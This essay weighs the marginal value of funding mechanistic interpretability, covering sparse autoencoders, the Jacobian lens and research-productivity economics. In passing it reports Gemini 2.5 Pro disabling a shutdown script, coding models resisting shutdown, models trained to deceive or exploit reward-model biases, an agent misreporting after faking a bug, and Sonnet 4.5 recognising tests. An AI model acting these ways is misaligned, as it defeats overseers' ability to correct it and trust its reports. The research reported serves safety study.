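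The DeepMind team's announcement came about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The decisive test used activations from one layer of one mid-sized model, and eight people signed the report. A small group could have run a similar test much earlier, once a decent SAE for such a model existed. Meanwhile, the extra researchers improved SAEs on a measure that, as the team later admitted, didn't show whether SAEs were useful.

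### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the team generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advised researchers to start from a goal that matters for safety, choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. For projects that begin from curiosity, the team aims to decide within two weeks whether a direction looks promising. It no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering itself, but accepts that others might reasonably keep trying.

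Its study of shutdown resistance shows how much this changed the work. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. An interpretability team might once have spent months searching for a self-preservation circuit. Instead the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and it then always complied. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with that instruction.)

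Nobody looked inside the model. The team accepts that much of what it now proposes isn't mechanistic interpretability. It says the same of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing when it is being tested, but thinks interpretability researchers were best placed to do that work. This complicates any comparison of headcount with results, because money spent on training people to trace circuits may lead to useful work of other kinds, which a count of mechanistic results would miss.

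The team also thinks that too many people already favour curiosity-driven basic science, so an additional researcher would probably achieve more on practical tasks. It finds it hard to tell, though, how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, works differently. It follows interesting questions wherever they lead and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check. One of Lindsey's projects, on how a model represents its "Assistant" character, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found something, well past DeepMind's two weeks. The DeepMind team attributes the group's success to excellent judgement and to early access to new models and private training data. Other groups could not quickly gain either of these by hiring another hundred people.

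*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from the same month, defends the original goal. It argues that researchers have been finding simpler circuits that match the model's behaviour more rigorously, and that a full mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The DeepMind team sees little sign of such an understanding for large models. Bigger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which shows no sign of disappearing. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes its role hard to establish. Neither side yet has a test that would settle the matter.

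### After the cutback

SAE research continued even at DeepMind, where the team stopped treating better SAEs as a research goal but kept making SAEs for others to use. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs and related tools for five sizes of the newer Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They cite as their reason a surge of work that uses SAEs to study what happens inside models and to trace circuits. All six authors had signed the March announcement. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the collection on 19 December, presents it as a service to the safety community.

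Doubts about the dictionaries themselves have grown. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result makes it harder to believe that a dictionary lists a model's true concepts. A dictionary can still be useful for suggesting what to investigate, as the question-mark feature was.

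The most prominent result of 2026 didn't need an SAE to find its main object. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to put into words but hadn't. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, change the activations at the last layer, for the current word and all later ones. The average over 1,000 prompts gives a grid of numbers, J. The "Jacobian lens" then scores every token in the model's vocabulary:

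scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations under study, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens. The top few tokens are a readable summary of h. Averaging over many prompts is essential because it separates what the model could output in general from what it happens to be about to output.

The summaries often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. These words included "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to exploit the biases of reward models, much like the model in the auditing game. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations they had found, the model still produced fluent text but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

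They also used the finding to change a model, training Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Nobody interrupted it in the tests, but its average dishonesty score still fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work. When the researchers removed the ethics-related directions that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked through those directions. A second test, on deceptive role-play, gave less clear evidence because removing the directions also made the untrained model worse. Another AI model graded the answers in both tests.

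Anthropic requested a public review from Nanda, who reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that he and his collaborators replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He found the evidence for an internal working memory overwhelming but wasn't convinced of all the finer details. He expects the lens to help auditors form hypotheses, but also to raise many false alarms and possibly miss important things. It works well with as few as ten short prompts. It identifies the concepts a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them, so it doesn't revive the hope of complete reverse-engineering. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticizes the paper's comparison with human consciousness, arguing that a theory built only on what a system can report is scientifically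 trivial, but it doesn't challenge the practical results.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for spending less

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that companies and institutes had put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability for over a decade, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. They wanted funders to scale the field down and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

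Part of their argument is that any explanation a person can hold in mind must leave out nearly everything about a language model, because such an explanation fits in about a paragraph and the model's weights fill terabytes. The omissions will include unusual cases, where the dangers often lie. They compare the model to the weather, another complex system with countless weak interactions, which meteorologists forecast without tracking each molecule. They add that if the model really did follow a few simple rules, engineers could have built something far smaller.

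The rest of the argument consists of five disappointments. Researchers found it hard to interpret pictures of what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers scrambled layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind spent months finding components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The fifth disappointment is sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

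Only the Chinchilla study and SAEs are plainly mechanistic interpretability in the sense used here. Neuron pictures were a forerunner, and the BERT result concerns the kind of single-neuron interpretation that SAEs were meant to replace. Saliency maps hardly belong on the list, since Olah chose the field's name to distinguish it from them. A broader definition would include them. Barez and colleagues, for example, count work from as early as the 1980s as part of the field's history. But a definition that broad should credit the field with the benefits of all that earlier work as well as its shortcomings.

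The field was also tiny for most of the period. If each of the ten organisations in the 2025 headcount had employed its full 2025 staff from its founding year, together they would have put in 284 person-years by the end of 2024, over 40 per cent of them in 2024 alone. This estimate exaggerates their early size but leaves out DeepMind, OpenAI and most academics. Doubling the total to account for the missing teams gives only about 570 person-years. Hendrycks and Hiscott were judging a decade of research, but most of the work was recent.

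The essay that described the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent" leaves out the attribution graphs and the auditing game, both published two months earlier. The strongest practical results, from the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the Jacobian lens, came after the essay, and its description is no longer accurate.

These later successes don't simply refute Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits behind them. They describe using it in their own side's research, so they have an interest in the answer, as Amodei does. The direction that researchers subtracted in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and is the kind of tool Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. SAE features are also patterns across many neurons, so the two approaches overlap more than the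 essay suggests. The evidence since May 2025 supports work on models' internals more than it supports full reverse-engineering.

Their point about compression is correct, since no paragraph can reproduce what a terabyte of weights does. But an auditor may only need to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and the answer can be short. Their worry about unusual cases is harder to dismiss. A detector that works on every example researchers can think of may still miss an important one they didn't anticipate, and neither the Sonnet audit nor the lens rules this out.

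A poor average return doesn't settle whether more researchers would help. Imagine that a field has spent 500 person-years without any useful result, 450 of them on a method that researchers have now ruled out. The next person-year could be valuable if it goes to a different method, or worthless if every method runs into the same obstacle. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from complexity that the obstacle is general, and this argument matters more for the funding decision than their list of failures. Similarly, a few good results from a small, well-placed team don't show that the next hundred recruits would produce more of them.

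### Potts's replies and the present state of safety uses

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, responds to sceptics without naming Hendrycks or Hiscott in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. He first addresses the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand. He replies that people built them and that they are closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity hasn't discouraged biologists. This is a reason to try, but it isn't evidence that a useful explanation exists. Biologists also study living things at many levels, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

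Potts lists cases in which interpretability improved AI, in reply to other sceptics who told him it hadn't. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining an image classifier to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. Long study of attention, the process by which transformers copy information between words, led to many basic improvements. The last example relies on a broad definition of interpretability, as Potts includes informal analysis of how networks behave. All three examples also made AI more capable, so they don't help interpretability catch up with AI.

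Some critics argue that whatever interpretability teaches engineers will soon be obsolete. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts answers that analysis can also lead to simple methods that scale well. For example, studies of how transformers keep track of word order helped to make very long prompts possible. He also recalls that people once dismissed neural networks and number theory as useless. These examples are a good reason not to rule a field out, but it would be just as easy to list neglected fields that stayed useless.

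Potts largely concedes the point on safety, writing that he still had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI changed its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

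That day came later in 2025, perhaps sooner than Potts expected, when Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. The audit that followed is the closest thing to the success story he lacked, although the method was simple and the understanding very incomplete.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether understanding models makes them safer. They discuss three main uses of this understanding: editing or erasing what a model knows, steering its behaviour by changing its activations, and monitoring those activations for signs of trouble. They are unsure whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, such as deception that behavioural tests can't catch. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial explanation, methods that fail once a model is in use, and attackers who exploit what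 researchers learn. They also list the risk that tracing circuits takes researchers away from other safety work.

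## How much progress an additional researcher brings

A funder deciding whether to pay for another interpretability researcher needs to know the marginal return, which is how much that person would add. The field's record since 2020 gives at best the average return, which is all the results divided by all the people who worked for them. The two can differ greatly. If fifty researchers had found everything there was to find and a hundred more had then repeated their work, the average would look respectable, but another researcher would add nothing. Nobody has measured the marginal return in mechanistic interpretability. Economists have come closer to measuring it in other sciences, and they have an equation that shows which facts about a field it depends on.

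### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that relates the growth of knowledge to the number of researchers and the knowledge already in hand. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) built *Are ideas getting harder to find?* around one. Its general form is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge, which economists measure through something it improves, such as the yield of a crop. Its growth rate is a percentage per year.
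- S is the number of researchers at work.
- α is a constant that covers everything else, such as how good the researchers' tools are.
- λ is the duplication exponent, which sets how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice, perhaps because some of them repeat each other's work.
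- β is the difficulty exponent, which sets how much harder further proportional gains become as knowledge accumulates. If it is 0, they get no harder. If it is 1, the same researchers make gains at half the percentage rate once A has doubled.

Nobody has estimated either exponent for interpretability, so the values in the following examples are only illustrative.

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, which is 1.41 if λ is 0.5, 1.68 if λ is 0.75, and 2 if λ is 1. The marginal return from adding a researcher is λ times the average return per researcher. In a field of 200 people, for example, each accounts on average for 0.5 per cent of the pace, so if λ is 0.5, hiring one more raises the pace by about 0.25 per cent.

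The difficulty exponent matters over longer periods. As A grows, the same staff make slower proportional progress, so a field that wants to keep up its pace has to keep hiring. Its staff must grow at β/λ times the growth rate of A. By the time knowledge has doubled, the field therefore needs 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers as before:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
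| β = 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| β = 3 | 64 | 16 | 8 |

To keep its pace after its knowledge doubles, a field of 200 researchers would need to grow to 12,800 in the worst of these cases and 230 in the best.

People who worry about AI safety mostly want a particular capability by a particular date, rather than steady growth forever. β doesn't affect the proportion of time saved by having a larger field work towards such a goal, because a field twice the size goes through the same stages of difficulty, each 2^λ times as fast. A goal that would take a field of constant size ten years would take one twice as large 7.1 years if λ is 0.5, 5.9 years if λ is 0.75, and 5 years if λ is 1.

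The saving is smaller if the field was going to grow anyway, because a growing field does most of its work in the later years, when it would have been large even without the funder. Suppose that the field would have grown by 21 per cent a year, the rate that the Effective Altruism Forum post estimated for technical AI safety, and that a funder doubles the field's size at every date. Work that would have taken ten years then takes 7.9, 7.4 or 7.1 years, depending on λ. The value of λ matters little in this example, since the funder saves between two and three years in every case. But the example is too optimistic, because it assumes that each recruit is fully productive on the first day, with no delays for hiring and training.

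### Chips, crops and medicine

Many models of economic growth had assumed that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. To test this, Bloom and colleagues divided each area's growth rate by its number of researchers and called the result research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a less able recruit on a lower salary counts as less than one researcher. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), a working paper with the same title, gives the detailed figures.

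The best-known case is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The factor ranges from 8 on the narrowest measure of the industry's research spending to 26 on the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347, but that is a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

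Research productivity has fallen in other areas too. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the effort spent on improving corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. In drug development, research effort rose ninefold after 1970, and by 2014 each unit of effort produced a fifth as many new drugs. Research productivity for the American economy as a whole halved about every 13 years. But cotton research became slightly more productive if work on crop protection is included, and research productivity rose at 22 per cent of the 1,712 companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow over two decades. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and also found research productivity falling.

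A steep fall in research productivity doesn't mean that a field is unusually hard. The difficulty exponents in the table, which assume that λ is 1, put chips at the easy end:

| Area | β | Researchers needed to keep the pace after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Company sales, firms followed for three decades | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the American economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
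| Corn yields, research on seed and crop protection | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Corn yields, research on seed only | 7.2 | 147 times |

Each doubling of chip density needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Research productivity fell so far because the industry went through more than twenty doublings, all funded by strong demand for better chips. Corn yields, by comparison, did not double between 1969 and 2009.

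A β borrowed for interpretability could therefore be anywhere between 0.2 and 7.2. It would also depend on how A is measured, and interpretability has no agreed measure. Anthropic's SAE dictionaries grew from over 4,000 features in October 2023 to over 30 million in May 2024. If A is the number of features, knowledge grew more than 7,000-fold in seven months, which would mean ideas were rapidly getting easier to find. If A is the ability to detect harmful prompts, SAEs added nothing to what a linear probe could already do. If A is the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, it can't double again once it has passed 50 per cent, so the equation must eventually stop holding.

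Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of the study, objects to measuring knowledge in percentages. It argues that chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first. The draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, which means each researcher was adding over a million times as many transistors as before. Whether ideas had become "harder" to find depends on whether someone cares about doublings or about transistors. For AI safety, a different unit might matter. An auditor who improves from detecting deception in 90 per cent of cases to 99 per cent raises the success rate by a tenth but cuts the number of missed cases by nine-tenths.

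### Estimates of the duplication exponent

Long-run trends give a much more reliable estimate of the ratio of β to λ than of either exponent. If λ were 0.5, the chip figures would imply a β of 0.1 rather than 0.2, but each doubling would need the same number of researchers. A funder can use the ratio to work out how fast a field has to grow, but the effect of doubling the staff next year depends on λ alone.

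Bloom and colleagues set the exponent λ to 1 partly because economists don't agree on a better value. One economist has considered a value above 1, which could arise if researchers benefit from a larger network of colleagues. Bloom and colleagues also suspect that λ depends on how quickly a field grows. Doubling a field within a year could force it to hire less talented people and put many of them on the same problems. These effects might be much smaller if the growth were spread over decades. Since interpretability has grown quickly, and many people want it to grow faster still, the short-run value of λ is probably more relevant than the long-run value, and it is probably lower.

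Estimates from older studies vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists exponents for how strongly new ideas respond to research input, which range from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace of new ideas by 7 per cent at the lowest exponent and by 80 per cent at the highest. Several of the estimates rely on patent counts, however, which measure output rather than progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, reports that one analysis of many earlier studies found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input. It also warns that economists have trouble choosing whether to measure input in dollars or full-time researchers, and output in patents or productivity.

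AI research seems a closer comparison than corn. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a return (λ divided by β) of about 1.25 for software research, citing 2024 estimates by Erdil and colleagues for computer vision, computer chess and other domains. This means that each doubling of research input eventually yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so the same computing power does about 2.4 times as much. To keep efficiency growing at the same pace, research input would have to rise 1.7-fold with each doubling of efficiency, more than for chips but less than for company sales.

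This figure is very uncertain. *GATE* sets the difficulty exponent at 0.32 and allows for roughly a tenfold range. If that range centres on 0.32, the exponent runs from about 0.1 to 1, and the return could be from 0.4 to 4. The duplication exponent is even less reliable, because *GATE* uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another, perhaps by mistake. The model starts with research spending of $5 billion a year and efficiency growth of 70 per cent a year. Doubling the spending would raise growth to 92 per cent with an exponent of 0.4, but only to 77 per cent with 0.14.

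A more basic problem with using software research as a guide to interpretability is that progress in software is easier to measure. A team that makes a chess program faster can confirm it the same day by comparing how much computing the old and new versions need for the same result. Researchers who improved SAEs on reconstruction scores had no such check, and worked for over a year before a practical test showed how little the improvement was worth. Such wasted effort lowers the return on extra staff, and estimates based on software would leave it out.

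### What happened when money or scientists suddenly changed

Trends can also mislead, because promising fields attract money and people whether or not the new recruits contribute anything. Several natural experiments avoid this problem.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) identifies differences in funding that had little to do with how promising the research was. It uses the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of scientists score each grant application, and each institute funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. An application just below the cut-off gets nothing, though it is nearly as good as one just above it. Azoulay and colleagues grouped the applications near the cut-off by disease, scientific approach and year. If luck alone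 decided these cases, about half the applications in each group would win. A group in which more than half won had therefore received a windfall largely unrelated to its promise.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues followed citations from company patents to NIH-funded research. They also counted related patents that cited none of it, in case public money merely replaced private research. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 3.1 for an early version of the study, and a revised working paper (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) gives 2.3. In all versions, more money led to more patents.

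This estimate comes close to what a funder wants to know, because it measures what happened when a research area got somewhat more money than it would otherwise have had. The marginal return was clearly above zero in a large, mature field. The estimate can't show whether that return was falling, which would require the same measurement at several levels of funding. Patents also vary enormously in value, and many are worth little.

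Half of the additional patents that resulted from medical research grants were for a different disease than the grant targeted. Interpretability research may also have benefits outside its intended area. For example, DeepMind's interpretability team explained a model's resistance to shutdown without examining the model's internals. Someone who judged an interpretability grant only by the circuits it helped researchers find could miss much of its value.

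The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the West is less encouraging. For decades the Soviet government tightly restricted their contact with foreign colleagues, and officials even opened their letters, so Soviet and American mathematics developed different specialities. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research.

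Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose topics overlapped with Soviet specialities with those whose topics did not. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to fall, so neither group had chosen its topics with émigré Soviet mathematicians in mind. The Americans with overlapping topics became less productive, and were less likely to write a highly successful paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans with Soviet-like research programmes did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains of the émigrés' students.

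The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the papers that American mathematicians no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. Yet in 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that the Soviet visits had been "fantastic". Both could be right, since a department can learn a great deal from a new colleague and still have no job for the next young American.

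The émigrés partly replaced other mathematicians, so their arrival doesn't show that λ is close to zero. It would if the number of mathematicians had risen sharply and the number of papers had stayed the same. Borjas and Doran suggest that university posts, funding and readers' attention were all limited. A foundation that pays for new interpretability posts eases the shortage of posts and funding, but it doesn't add experienced supervisors, places at leading conferences or access to companies' unreleased models, so newcomers would compete with existing researchers for those. The number of papers may also understate what mathematics gained, if the émigrés' papers contained ideas that Americans would not have had.

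Nazi Germany, by contrast, suddenly lost many scientists when the government dismissed them in the 1930s. Bombing also destroyed university buildings during the war. Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of these losses on scientific output in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Losing 10 per cent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of the physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Dismissing star scientists reduced output much more than dismissing others.

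These results support spending money on people, but they are closer to the average return per researcher than to the return from adding one more. The dismissed scientists were established, and some were among the best in the world. A funder who expands interpretability today mostly adds people whom the field would not otherwise have hired. The field might have started years later if Chris Olah had chosen another subject, but we can infer little from that about what the 201st researcher would add.

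Borjas and Doran describe studies suggesting that star scientists mainly help the people who work with them directly. Doctoral students in Germany suffered when they lost an eminent supervisor, and co-authors of prominent scientists became much less productive after those scientists died. But scientists in Germany whose colleagues were dismissed did not become less productive. If interpretability works the same way, hiring one excellent researcher would benefit a handful of trainees and collaborators but have little effect on the rest of the field.

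The finding about buildings may not carry over either. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less, and the reduction persisted. In mechanistic interpretability, the equivalent of specialised equipment is computing power and access to a model's weights. In the auditing game, only the team without the weights and training data failed. A recruit who lacks both computing power and access to weights may add much less than a headcount would suggest.

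### Whether a young field gives better returns

Most of this evidence comes from established fields. Mechanistic interpretability had only a handful of researchers in 2020, and adding a researcher could bring either more or less progress than it would in an older science.

Cancer research gives some support for higher returns. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life each published clinical trial saved per 100,000 people. The number rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. In breast cancer, it fell from around 16 to less than one. They suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find before they become harder to find. Early work might supply methods that make later discoveries easier. However, cancer research was not a new field in 1975, and the estimate relies on five-year survival rates, which rise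 when doctors detect the disease earlier, even if nobody lives longer.

Interpretability may also have easy discoveries left. Small groups traced the name circuit in GPT-2 small and published early results on SAEs. The Jacobian lens needs so few prompts that a student with an open model can use it on questions nobody has asked. There are also many models, each with many behaviours to study. Someone studying how a model adds numbers doesn't have to wait for someone studying how it refuses requests. With enough separate questions, λ could be close to 1 for a while, which is essentially Amodei's case for hiring.

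The questions may be less separate than they look, because so many projects rest on the same concepts. Suppose there are ten possible ways to divide a model's activations into meaningful parts, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being good enough to build on. If ten teams each try a different one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten choose the most fashionable method, the chance is 10 per cent, however many circuits they trace with it. Something like this happened with SAEs. Adding researchers who share the same assumption adds few independent attempts, so it does little to raise the chance that one succeeds.

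Some of the work also has to happen in order. Researchers couldn't test whether SAE features help to detect harmful prompts until someone had trained a decent SAE, and it made little sense to redesign the method before seeing the results. Suppose a result takes six years, two for steps that must be done in order and four for work that researchers can divide among themselves. Twice as many researchers would finish in four years and ten times as many in 2.4, but no number of researchers could finish in less than two. In such a field, λ starts fairly high and falls as the field grows, so no single value of λ would describe it accurately.

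Returns are probably lower for complete reverse-engineering, where nearly everything depends on finding the right units of analysis, than for practical work on today's models. Nobody has the records to check this, but researchers and funders could start to keep them:

| What to record | Sign of high returns | Sign of low returns |
|---|---|---|
| How many projects begun in the same year address the same question | Little overlap, even as staff numbers rise | Overlap rises with staff numbers |
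| Time from a method's first publication to a decisive test of it | Falls as more people join | Stays the same |
| Hours needed to explain a fixed behaviour in a fixed model to a fixed standard | Fall from year to year | Stay the same or rise |
| Share of findings that still hold up two years later | Steady or rising | Falls as the field grows |
| Useful results from existing researchers on topics that attract a crowd | Keep pace with quieter topics | Fall behind quieter topics |

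Overlap between research projects is the most direct evidence about λ, but some overlap is valuable. In 2023, two groups published SAE results within weeks of each other, and each result made the other more believable. Measuring how long it takes to reach a decisive test would show whether progress is limited by the number of researchers or by the need for earlier results. SAEs went a long time without a practical test because of what researchers chose to work on, not because of a staff shortage.

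To measure progress, a team could every year record the hours it takes to retrace the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict names, with the tools then current. If the hours fell, the cause might be the field's growth, but it might also be cheaper computing or AI systems that do part of the work. Comparing crowded topics with quiet ones has a similar weakness, because newcomers choose topics that look promising, and those topics might have advanced faster anyway. Evidence from the Soviet mathematicians is less affected by this problem, because they had chosen their topics decades before anyone knew they would emigrate.

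A funder could run a cleaner test by choosing by lot among proposals near the cut-off and following the winners and losers for several years. A programme such as AI Forge could do this if it received more good proposals than it could pay for. But while NIH has decades of grants in hundreds of research areas, an interpretability programme might have ten borderline proposals in a year. With five winners and five losers, one exceptional paper would decide the comparison, so several funders would have to pool their results over many rounds. They would also need to follow researchers who never applied, because if a winner takes up a supervisor's time that would have gone to someone else, the grant adds less to the field than it appears to.

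## How new money and new researchers are absorbed

Before a grant for interpretability research produces results, the group that wins it has to hire someone, teach them the methods, find them a supervisor, get them a model and enough computing power, and choose a question. Any of these steps can stall, and doubling the grant doesn't double the speed of all of them. Interpretability is too young to have good records of these delays. American medical research has better records because the NIH has funded thousands of labs for decades and universities keep payroll records for each project.

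### From the award to the first papers

Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, matched payroll records from 72 university campuses with the employees' papers. The average lab spent 68 per cent of its direct costs, and about three-quarters of any additional money, on employees. The researchers compared each lab with itself in other years, so that a lab's lasting strengths couldn't explain the results. An extra $100,000 led to roughly 0.8 more papers by the lab's employees, and over half of that gain came in the third year after the money arrived. Since the average lab's employees published 27 papers a year, the gain was about 3 per cent. The papers' average citation score didn't change.

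Most of the additional papers would not have appeared in an ordinary grant report. Only about 0.12 papers per $100,000 both came from the lab's people and acknowledged its grants. The rest came largely from trainees, staff and other faculty, often on projects that didn't involve the head of the lab. If interpretability grants work the same way, a funder who counts only the papers that acknowledge its grants will miss most of the papers its money produced.

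The three-year delay is probably too long for interpretability. Many interpretability experiments run in an afternoon, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Nanda reports that trainees new to the field often publish at a leading conference within months. But funders mostly want researchers who can choose good questions without help, which takes much longer to learn than publishing a first paper.

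Gaps in funding can undo some of this training. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) studied NIH-funded labs whose grant renewals came late. In the two years around the delay, these labs cut monthly spending by an average of over 20 per cent, and by over 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Labs with other grants cut less. A professor who hires an engineer on one of AI Forge's twelve-month awards faces the same problem when the award ends, and if the engineer leaves, the lab loses a year's training.

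Longer grants might also encourage bolder projects, but perhaps not among newcomers. In a national survey, Myers and Tham (2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made only tenured respondents more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made respondents less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race each other partly for money. Although the grants were hypothetical, the answers are plausible, since a doctoral student with four years of funding still needs papers to get the next job.

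### How much of the money goes into higher pay

Hiring more people may require paying everyone more. The economist Austan Goolsbee used American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly, so employers with new money bid for the same people. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence, gained most. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such rises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study.

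Suppose, with invented figures, that a field employs 200 people at $200,000 each, and a funder adds $20 million a year to the existing $40 million. At the old salary, the new money would pay for 100 more researchers. If competition raises the salary to $240,000, $8 million of the new money goes to raises for the existing 200, and the remaining $12 million hires only 50 more. The field's funding grows by 50 per cent, but its workforce grows by only 25 per cent. Employers without a grant also have to pay the higher salary, so some of them may hire fewer researchers. Goolsbee found that public money crowds out private research in this way.

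How much new funding enlarges the interpretability field depends on whom the funder wants to hire. The field has only a few hundred people, so it can recruit beginners from the far larger population of machine-learning engineers and students without raising their pay much. Experienced interpretability researchers are scarce and AI companies want them, so a university that offers one a higher salary may only move that person from one team to another. Such a move adds nobody to the field, but it can be worthwhile if the new employer publishes more or supervises more students.

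### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-documented case of a research system that had to absorb a lot of money quickly is the expansion of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget from 1998 to 2003. Congress wanted to double the budget within ten years, the Clinton administration chose five, and annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After inflation, the increase was 76 per cent, compared with 40 per cent over the previous decade. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6 per cent smaller in real terms than in 2004.

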